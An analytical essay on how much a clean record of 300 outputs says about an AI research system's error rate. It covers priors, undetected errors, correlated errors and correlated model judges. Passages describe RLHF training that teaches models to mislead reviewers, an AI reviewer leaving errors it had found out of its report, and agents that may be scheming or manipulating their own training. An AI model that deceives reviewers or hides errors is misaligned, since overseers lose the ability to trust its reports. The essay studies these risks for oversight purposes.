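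The group can allow for several possible error rates if the system is faulty. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the belief over several rates can only improve the prediction, compared with a single rate that explains the record equally well. If the faulty system might be fairly good or fairly bad, a clean record favours the fairly good versions over the fairly bad ones, and the fairly good versions will also do better in future. With a single rate, the record cannot shift belief towards a better one. So 83% is the minimum for anyone who gives faultlessness a prior probability of one half, provided the basic assumptions hold.

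For other priors and longer runs, the general expression is

(p + (1 − p)x^(1 + m/n))/(p + (1 − p)x),

which one again minimises over x. The result depends on m and n only through their ratio. With p = 0.9 and a future run five times as long as the past one, the minimum is about 94%, so the group could give 1,500 more outputs at least a 94% chance of being entirely correct.

| Prior | Chance of an error in output 301 | Chance that the next 300 are all correct | Chance that the next 3,000 are all correct |
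|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33% | 50% | 9% |
| Half on zero, half spread evenly | 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Half on zero, worst case for the rest | at most 0.09% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| Nine tenths on zero, worst case for the rest | at most 0.01% | at least 97% | at least 93% |

All four rows use the same 300 outputs. In every row, output 301 is very probably correct, but the probability that the next 3,000 outputs are all correct ranges from 9% to 99.7%, depending on the prior. A figure for a long run therefore leaves out most of the information if it is quoted without its prior.

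Each minimum also holds only for the question it was computed for. In the worst case for the next 300 outputs, the posterior probability that the system is faultless rises from 50% to 71%. But 71% is not a cautious estimate of faultlessness, because if the faulty alternative were a system with one error in a billion outputs, the record would not help distinguish the two, and the probability would stay at 50%.

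### The confidence horizon

One can also choose a minimum chance of no error and use the record so far to calculate how much future work can be done before that chance drops below the minimum. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the *confidence horizon*. They developed it for fleets of self-driving vehicles, where a company wants to know how much longer it can run its cars before the risk of an accident exceeds a limit.

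With the uniform prior, the group's horizon is only 15 outputs, meaning there is a 95% probability that the next 15 will all be correct. With a prior probability of one half that the system is faultless, and the worst case assumed for the other half, the horizon is 60. Bishop and colleagues tabulated the prior probability of faultlessness needed for different ratios of horizon to record length. Multiplying those ratios by the 300 outputs in the group's record gives the corresponding horizons.

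| Future outputs that must all be correct | Prior on faultlessness needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 60 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 300 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 900 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,500 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the top rows, the record raises confidence substantially. Someone who began with a 50% belief in faultlessness can be 95% confident about the next 60 outputs. In the bottom row, the record adds almost no confidence, since being 95% confident about 30,000 outputs takes a prior of nearly 95%. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 conclusion therefore still holds with this different method, but only for runs much longer than the record.

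But unlike the uniform prior, this method sets a minimum on the chance of an error-free future. A faultless system never fails, so that chance can't drop below p, the probability that the system is faultless, however long the future is. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) use this in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. An aircraft type may make between a hundred million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but it makes only about a thousand test flights. These tests can't justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but they may justify it for the first six months with a small fleet, if careful development has already given good reason to think the software faultless. Six months of safe flying then justify confidence in the next six, with more aircraft.

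The group could proceed in the same way. If the next 60 outputs are clean, its record grows to 360 and its horizon to 72. It reaches each horizon sooner if it uses the system more, but the risks add up. Four such steps take the record from 300 to about 620. Each step has a 95% chance of success, but the chance that all four succeed may be little more than 80%.

Unlike a catastrophic failure of flight software, an error in a research output can go unnoticed if the group stops checking. The 60 new outputs would then add little to the record. To extend its horizon, the group has to learn whether the outputs it relied on were correct.

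### What one error would do

Under the uniform prior, a single error doubles the estimated error rate and raises the 95% bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The same error defeats an argument that relied on the system being faultless. The error rate can't be zero, and if nothing else about the prior is specified, the guaranteed chance of a future without errors falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because when a product with a reputation for being faultless fails, engineers do withdraw it and look for the cause rather than keep the old estimate.

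Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), showed that after a fault is corrected, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing than to start a new record. With a uniform prior, a program needs 4,602 demands without a failure to justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. If it fails once along the way, the total rises to 9,229.

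Salako and Muhammad also extended the worst-case method to assessors who can give prior probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate. To test how much the exact shape of the uniform prior matters, they kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges and assumed the worst within each. The number of clean demands required then rose from 4,602 to between roughly 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the ranges and on how far ahead the claim reached. Most of the apparent support from 4,602 clean demands therefore came from the uniform prior's exact shape, which few assessors could defend.

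### Why a zero error rate is hard to believe

Any gain over the uniform prior depends on p, the prior probability that the error rate is zero, so the group has to ask whether a research system could be faultless at all. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues contrast two ways an expert might reason about a program, only the first of which supports a p above zero. The expert might think the program is so simple and well verified that its makers may have got it completely right, or that it is too complex to be correct and will fail eventually, though very rarely.

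A language model that does open-ended research is a clear case of the second. Bishop and colleagues doubt that the control functions of self-driving cars, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning, could have a failure rate of zero. They allow a substantial probability of a zero failure rate only for simple parts in simple environments, such as a monitor in a mine or factory that brakes when an obstacle comes too close. A research system faces more varied problems than a car does, and nobody can specify the correct output for each one in advance. Comparable systems have also made known errors, including the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts.

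Confidence in careful development has been badly misplaced before. Bishop and colleagues recall two expensive products that their makers had verified at length. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Strigini and Povyakalo add that experts judge probabilities well mainly where they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Hardly anyone has had such feedback on whether complex systems are faultless, and anyone relying on an older system's good record must also judge how similar the new system is.

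The group might settle for the weaker belief that the error rate is probably tiny. If it assigns a probability of one half to an error rate of at most one in 100,000, the minimum probability that the next 300 outputs are all correct drops from 83% by only about a quarter of a percentage point. But at one error in 100,000, the chance that 30,000 outputs are all correct is 74%, and it keeps falling as the run grows. Unlike a belief in faultlessness, this belief doesn't provide a minimum that holds for runs of any length. A higher limit on the error rate weakens the result even for short runs. If the group can only defend a limit of one in 1,000, the worst-case method will never give a minimum above 74% for the next 300 outputs, even after a million correct ones. It is hard to see what evidence, other than a very long record, would justify a limit of one in 100,000 for a system that writes research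 papers.

The case for giving an error rate of exactly zero some prior probability is strongest for proofs that Lean has checked. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step is small and does the same job every time, so it is reasonable to believe that it never accepts an invalid step. That belief covers the validity of the formal proof, but not whether the problem was translated correctly into Lean.

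The group therefore uses different priors for the two parts of its record. It assigns a substantial probability to a zero error rate for the validity of the Lean proofs, but no probability to a zero error rate for the analyses and experiments. Splitting the record leaves fewer outputs for estimating each error rate. If the analyses and experiments make up half of the 300 outputs, the 95% upper bound on their error rate is 2% instead of 1%, and the group can be 95% confident only that the next 7 will all be correct.

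## Correcting for errors that the checks miss

A reviewer who finds no error in an output may have overlooked one. The calculations so far assumed that this never happens. To drop that assumption, let d be the detection rate of the group's checks. An error only enters the group's log if the system makes it, with probability θ, and the checks then catch it, with probability d. The chance of a logged error is therefore θ × d per output, and a clean record limits only this product. By the rule of three, θ × d is at most about 3/n, so

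θ ≤ 3/(n × d).

The 95% upper bound on the error rate for the group's 300 outputs rises from 1% to 2% if the checks catch half of all errors, and to 10% if they catch a tenth. If checks catch a fraction d of errors, n outputs give about the same bound as n × d fully checked outputs, which is 150 in the first case and 30 in the second.

| Detection rate | 95% bound on the error rate | Wrong outputs hidden in the record at that bound | Chance that the next 300 are all correct (uniform prior) |
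|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 2 | 38% |
| 50% | 2% | 3 | 33% |
| 25% | 4% | 9 | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 27 | 9% |

The third column is roughly 3(1 − d)/d, which doesn't depend on n. A longer clean record could therefore contain as many hidden errors as a shorter one, but they would make up a smaller share of its outputs.

The same reasoning applies when reviewers catch some of a system's errors. Suppose 10% of its outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the reviewers reject 60 of them. They accept the other 940, of which 40 (about 4.3%) are wrong.

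A low detection rate doesn't weaken the colleague's case for skipping the usual check on output 301. The 300 earlier checks are direct evidence of how often such a check finds an error. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next one will find an error is still about 1/302. But the chance that output 301 contains an error rises to 0.7% if the detection rate d is 0.5, and to 3.3% if d is 0.1. The usual check would miss most of these additional errors, so it is no more useful than before. The group has a reason to look for a better check or to rely less on the output.

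The group also can't work out d, the share of errors that its checks catch, from the record. An error rate of 2% with d = 0.5 and an error rate of 10% with d = 0.1 both lead to one logged error per hundred outputs. A long clean record should also lower the group's opinion of its checks. Suppose a member starts with a uniform prior on the error rate and thinks d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the checks find nothing in 300 outputs, this member should become 90% sure that the checks are weak, because weak checks are about nine times as likely as strong ones to produce that result. A member who was already certain that the system errs once in a thousand outputs would only go from 50% to 56%, since even strong checks would probably have found nothing.

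### How many errors people find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. None of the reviewers spotted more than five.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some had taken a short training course, which made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded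 that it may slightly help reviewers detect errors.

Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

These percentages describe single errors and single reviewers, but the group needs to know what share of its wrong outputs the whole procedure would catch. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of other errors and reviewers, then one reviewer has a 66% chance of catching an output with three serious errors, and three reviewers have the same chance of catching an output with one. With one error and one reviewer, which may well be the usual case for a group with few specialists, the chance is only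 30%.

Papers that have passed review still contain many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading AI venues. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flagged mistake that might affect how readers interpret the results. The researchers checked 316 of the flags themselves and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%.

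Those two figures allow a rough correction. If 83% of the flags are right and the checker finds 60% of all mistakes, the true average is 4.7 × 0.83/0.60, or about 6.5 per paper. This assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. It also assumes that the flags are equally reliable in all papers, although the researchers tested them only in papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

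### How many errors AI systems find

AI reviewers now find a larger share of planted errors than the medical reviewers did, although the papers and errors were different. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 of them and the worst found 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems. The highest detection rate was 71% on the astrophysics papers and 81% on the machine-learning papers.

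Detection rates differ widely between kinds of error. On the astrophysics papers, a coding agent with detailed instructions found 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the errors in how a paper described its sources. Detection also depends on the instructions. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, the same agent, with the same model and tools, found 29% of all errors instead of 61%. It wrote no programs to check the numbers, although it could have. A log entry saying that an AI reviewer found no errors is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the reviewer's instructions.

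Detection rates are lower for faulty reasoning. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system found 27% of the errors, and three others found between 15% and 21%. The best system had recorded some of the errors it missed in its working log but left them out of its review. The systems used different models from those in the other two studies, so the test doesn't prove that reasoning errors are harder to find.

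For the group's 300 outputs, the bound would be 1.2% if the checks caught 81% of errors and 3.7% if they caught 27%. Both detection rates come from tests on errors that researchers planted in papers written mostly or entirely by people, while the group's outputs come from an AI system.

### Why errors in AI work may be harder to find

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

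An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 50 of them conspicuous and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 in total and d is 50%. Further training then removes 45 of the conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones. The system now makes 55 errors per 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find an average of 9.5 of them, so d has dropped to 17%.

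The system seems five times as reliable to the reviewers, although its error rate has not even halved. The number of errors they miss per 1,000 outputs has fallen only from 50 to about 45. If they assumed they still caught 50% of errors, they would estimate 19 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of the actual 55.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic scores meant to stand in for human approval. People then judged work from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring method and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained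 models wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the common faults people look for, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers didn't see the stories, so training could reward persuasive arguments but could hardly reward correct answers. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one of the three settings with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and scores no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive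 to mislead.

The size of the drop that Wen and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. But the criticism doesn't affect their finding that, even before the approval training, people under time pressure accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about the stories.

Bowkis and colleagues give a second reason to expect a low detection rate: AI systems make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. They imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested can read the name and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would probably not do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Once a reviewer notices the mistake, it is easy to correct, and they will look for it next time. But subtler clues could also reveal the test, and a reviewer might never think to check for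 those.

### How a good record weakens the checks

The detection rate can also fall because the system has done well. A reviewer who has read 200 outputs without finding an error has little reason to expect one in the next, and may read it faster. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this automation complacency. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents produce so much work that reviewers may feel pressed to rush, and will then miss more errors. In Kuhle's model, checking fewer papers is a sensible use of time, and reading less carefully may be too.

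A group overestimates its evidence when it counts a quick reading as a full check. Suppose its reviewers caught 60% of errors in the first hundred outputs, 40% in the second hundred and 20% in the third. The record is equivalent to 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 fully checked outputs, and the upper bound on the error rate is 2.5%. If the group measured the detection rate only at the start and applied it throughout, it would count 180 outputs and get a bound of 1.7%. The last hundred outputs added only a third as much evidence as the first hundred, although they look the same in the log.

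The decline also reinforces itself, because reviewers who read less closely find fewer errors, and the better-looking record gives them even less reason to read closely. The group can't tell from the log alone whether this has happened, since logged errors fall both when the system improves and when reviewers pay less attention. It has to measure the detection rate separately, and more than once.

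### Three ways to measure the detection rate

One way is to have two reviewers check the same work independently and compare what they find. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch, so the method is called capture-recapture. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of outputs, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If those 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is

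12 × 10/6 = 20.

The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain, and their joint detection rate is about 80%.

The estimate assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find, but some errors are easy for everyone. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors different AI reviewers found and got correlations between 0.2 and 0.54, where zero would mean that the overlap was no larger than chance. If two reviewers each find half of the errors, correlations in that range make the capture-recapture estimate between a sixth and a third too low. If they find fewer, the estimate is even lower relative to the true number.

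Reviewers that work differently give better estimates. The correlation between two of the strongest systems in the same study was 0.27 overall but only about 0.04 on numerical errors and on errors about sources, so it helps to estimate each kind of error separately. Two runs of one model would be a bad choice, since Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

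Errors that no reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. If the batch contained another 20 such errors, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20. The method also works only if the reviewers find some errors. For the group's clean record, both reviewers' lists would be empty and the formula would become zero divided by zero, so the group could only use the method on other work, such as early drafts with known faults.

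A deep re-check of a random sample does work on a clean record. The group could draw 30 of its 300 outputs at random and have specialists spend two weeks on each instead of a few days. Suppose they find errors in two. That suggests that about 20 of the 300 accepted outputs are wrong, although with so small a sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 66. The usual checks found none of these errors, so they must catch very few of the errors in this kind of work.

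If the specialists find no errors in the sample of 30, it supports an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate. If the usual checks catch only a tenth of errors, finding none in all 300 outputs supports the same bound, so 30 thorough checks can be as informative as 300 poor ones. But the specialists can miss errors too. If half of all errors escape both them and the usual checks, the true number is twice the specialists' estimate, and the usual checks catch only half the share of errors that they seem to.

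The group can also plant errors in some outputs and see how many its reviewers report. Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs contain them, and somebody has to keep a list so the planted errors don't end up in accepted work. Suppose the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the reviewers have become less attentive, and knowing that some outputs contain errors should help keep them alert.

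The result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. The AI systems found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he had to revise it several times. The harder errors were often deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Together, the systems found 93 of the final 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

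Unlike the other two methods, this one can reveal errors that every reviewer misses, because the person who plants an error knows it is there. But it can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought of planting. Litvak considered correcting for the mix of errors in real papers by dividing the number found of each kind by the detection rate for that kind. If reviewers catch 10% of one kind, each error they find would stand for ten. He notes that this fails for kinds that no system can find, since the detection rate is zero and any number of them could be present.

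Lean should detect close to 100% of invalid steps in a formal proof, so the correction matters most for the group's analyses and experiments, which make up half of its 300 outputs. With perfect checks, 150 clean outputs gave a bound of 2% on the error rate. At the measured detection rate of 60%, the bound is 3.3%, and at 36%, the lower end of the range, it is 5.5%.

Even these figures leave out errors of kinds that no reviewer would notice and nobody thought to plant. If such errors make up a share v of the total, the detection rate for all errors is only d × (1 − v), and the bound becomes

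θ ≤ 3/(n × d × (1 − v)).

If v is one half, the bound of 3.3% doubles to 6.6%. The group can't estimate v from its own checks, so it has to state the value it assumes. For tasks on which no reviewer is reliable, v may be close to one, and the formula then gives no useful bound.

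## Correcting for errors that outputs share

The same sign error spoiled three of OpenAI's October manuscripts, and a single faulty checking program accepted dozens of invalid certificates from the Purdue agents. The standard calculations don't account for shared errors like these because they treat the group's 300 outputs as independent.

All outputs from one AI system come from the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, so a misconception from the training data can turn up in any of them. Outputs from the same project also share code, data, methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI outputs to have more similar errors than human ones, because human researchers don't share weights or a training process.

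### Counting projects instead of outputs

Suppose the 300 outputs come from 12 projects of 25 outputs each, and each project stands or falls together. If its central definition or main data set is wrong, all 25 outputs are wrong, and otherwise all 25 are right. The group has then seen only 12 independent results. The 95% upper bound on the error rate becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/12),

or about 22% instead of 1%.

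This changes the answer to the colleague who wants to skip a check. If output 301 starts a thirteenth project, then by Laplace's rule its chance of being wrong is 1/14 (7%). A wrong result would set the group back sixty days, so skipping the check loses 4.3 days on average and saves three, and the group should check. If output 301 belongs to one of the 12 existing projects, it is almost certainly right under the same assumption, because the other outputs in that project were right.

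Shared errors can be easier to catch, since an error that affects 25 outputs gives reviewers 25 chances to notice it. If they have an independent 60% chance of noticing it at each reading, they will almost never miss it, and the bound stays at 22%. But if a reviewer who overlooks the error once overlooks it every time, 25 readings are no more likely to catch it than one, and the bound rises to 37%. Reviewers could overlook a definition mistranslated into Lean in this way throughout a project.

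### The effective sample size

Different projects by the same model are rarely all right or all wrong together, but their errors aren't fully independent either. The *correlation* r between the errors in two outputs measures where they fall between these extremes. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the outputs are always right or wrong together. With an error rate of 1% and r = 0.05, finding an error in one output raises the chance of an error in another from 1% to about 6%.

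If every pair of outputs has the same correlation r, the average of n outputs varies by chance as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the *effective sample size*:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For n = 300 and r = 0.05, the effective sample size is 300/15.95, or about 19. Ten times as many outputs would hardly increase it, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here.

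| How the 300 outputs depend on each other | Effective sample size | 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 300 | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 within each of 12 projects, none between projects | 52 | 5.6% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between every pair | 19 | 15% |
| Each of 12 projects stands or falls together | 12 | 22% |

The bounds in the two middle rows are rough because the formula describes how much an average varies. The correlation alone doesn't determine the probability of a record with no errors. In one common model, the beta-binomial, all 300 outputs share an error rate that varies from one run of outputs to the next. With the same correlation of 0.05, that model gives a bound of about 5.5% instead of 15%.

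The group also can't estimate r from a clean record, because the record has no errors to compare. The group would have to check whether errors in earlier drafts or rejected work cluster by project, method or data set.

### When more clean results lower confidence

If the group collects a longer record to solve the problem, the confidence it can justify may eventually fall. Salako and Zhao (2022) showed how this can happen in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, for an assessor who isn't sure that test results are independent. Their three example assessors began 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a reactor's protection software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Each also gave a 5% probability to positively correlated results, where failures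 tend to follow failures and successes follow successes. As clean tests accumulated, the confidence each could justify rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

A small example shows why. Suppose the group considers only three explanations for its record:

- The system errs in one output out of a thousand, independently each time (prior probability 75%).
- The system errs in one output out of twenty, independently each time (20%).
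- The system is wrong about one topic in twenty, and all the outputs so far concern a single topic, on which it is either always right or always wrong (5%).

The second explanation soon becomes implausible, since a system that errs so often would have made a mistake by now. This raises the group's confidence in the first. But the chance of a clean record keeps shrinking under the first explanation as the record grows, while it stays at 95% under the third. A system with an error rate of one in a thousand should make about three errors in 3,000 outputs, and has only a 5% chance of making none.

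| Clean outputs | Probability that the error rate is one in a thousand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 300 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 44% |

If one of the 300 outputs had contained an error, the group's confidence in the first explanation would have risen from 92% to nearly 100%. The error would have ruled out the third explanation, under which the outputs are either all right or all wrong, and the second would have led to about 15 errors.

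The example exaggerates how much seeing an error helps, because it leaves out weaker correlations. In Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a few failures rule out only perfect correlation. The assessor then needs a long run of successes to rebuild confidence, and a longer one if the failures came in a row. If the assessor had thought positive correlation at least as likely as a very reliable system, the method gives no confidence after a few isolated failures, however many successes follow.

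The falling confidence is about the error rate across all topics. After 3,000 clean outputs on the topic the group has already covered, the next one on that topic would still almost certainly be right. The fall also depends on ruling out a system that never errs. If the first explanation were a faultless system, its probability would climb to 94% and stay there. Salako and Zhao prove a similar result for their model. For the group, this exception applies only to the validity of its Lean proofs.

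A long clean record can come from test cases that happen to be easy or a faulty procedure for recognising failures, rather than from a good system. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to rule out both with other evidence before running more tests. Drawing the next problems from unfamiliar topics would help more than another thousand outputs of the same sort, and so would planting errors to see whether the group's reviewers find them.

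### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model used as a checker may not give an independent opinion, because it can share the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

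Later studies found the same pattern in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

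*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes. The judges came from seven model families and had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

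Newer models' errors are no less correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each model was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

To see what this means for a checker, suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time. With a correlation of r between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

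0.08² + r × 0.08 × 0.92.

If r is zero, both models are wrong 0.6% of the time, and the second is right in 92% of the cases where the first is wrong. If r is 0.56, both are wrong 4.8% of the time, and the second repeats about 60% of the first one's errors, so it can catch only about 40%. For the group's 300 outputs, again treated as independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.5% if r is 0.56 and 1.1% if r is zero.

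Part of the measured overlap may not be real. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. This could explain a larger share of the apparent errors when the models are more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the key for a set of weaker judges, the correlation barely changed, but those judges were already wrong more than a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an automated judge of a different type. The paper lists unstated marking conventions and shared training among the possible causes but could not separate them.

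All these tasks are also much simpler than reviewing research, and a reviewer who reads an argument may notice a flaw they would miss when solving the problem themselves. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong second model found 58% of the factual errors and 53% of the inconsistencies in the work it reviewed. But the best two set-ups found only 26% to 31% of the errors that required knowing the context in which the work would be used to spot.

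I would use a second model, but I wouldn't count its approval as an independent check. Choosing one from another company helps little. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same one. The correlation between leading and much weaker models was only 0.07, but weaker models also miss more errors. The group will probably get more from a check that works differently, such as a Lean proof, a repeat of the experiment with new code, or a specialist who hasn't seen the model's argument.

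### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

Dependence between outputs causes a separate problem when someone combines many of them into one conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them may be invalid. A reader who treated the papers as independent evidence would miss this risk and conclude that scheming is very unlikely.

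An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming is 20% before anyone reads the ten papers. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes one time in three. If the tests are independent, the chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is (1/3)^10, or one in 59,049. After ten passes, the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming falls to about one in 236,000.

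Now suppose the tests work only if the shared theory is right, which has a probability of 90%. If the theory is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. The chance that a scheming agent passes all k tests is then

0.9 × (1/3)^k + 0.1,

which never drops below 10%.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if all rest on one theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
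| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the risk is almost 6,000 times as high as it would be if the papers' errors were independent. The last five papers barely reduce the risk, and another hundred of the same kind would leave it at 2.4%. One study that raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would cut it to 0.25%.

The ten papers in this example need not contain any mistakes. Each could report its test accurately and state that its conclusion has a 10% chance of failing because of the theory. The assessor makes the error by treating ten mentions of the same doubt as ten separate doubts. Bowkis and colleagues think an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong in this way even though every paper behind it is right.

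Outputs can share errors that come from the agents, the human reviewers or the research process. Agents trained with the same reward model, the program that scores answers during training, inherit its biases. Reviewers also share biases, and papers borrow each other's methods and concepts. An assessor can easily spot that two papers use the same technique, but may never notice an assumption that the whole field takes for granted.

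Comparing papers in pairs can also miss errors that a larger group shares. Suppose that either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and that these four cases are equally likely. Errors in any two of the papers are then independent, yet the chance that all three are wrong is 25%, twice what it would be if all three were independent. The pattern of shared errors can also change from one agent to the next. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

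Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same weakness. They expect it to be worse with AI agents, because the agents have more in common than human researchers do and produce many more papers to combine. But they don't measure how strongly errors in AI alignment research are correlated. The studies of model judges make their concern plausible but don't show how large the effect is in research.

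An assessor could let an agent pick out a few key papers. This would leave fewer connections to trace, but the assessor would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a body of research into a few new studies that people can check, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. The evidence would be easier to read, but if the original papers all rest on a false theory, the new studies could predict their conclusions perfectly and still be wrong about the agent, so someone has to test the theory itself.

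## Allowing for rare errors with serious consequences

A system that errs in one output out of a thousand has a 74% chance of producing 300 correct outputs in a row. Over its next 10,000 outputs, it will make about ten errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is about one in 22,000. A longer record helps only up to a point. A record of 3,000 correct outputs would largely rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, but a system that errs once in 10,000 outputs would still produce such a record 74% of the time.

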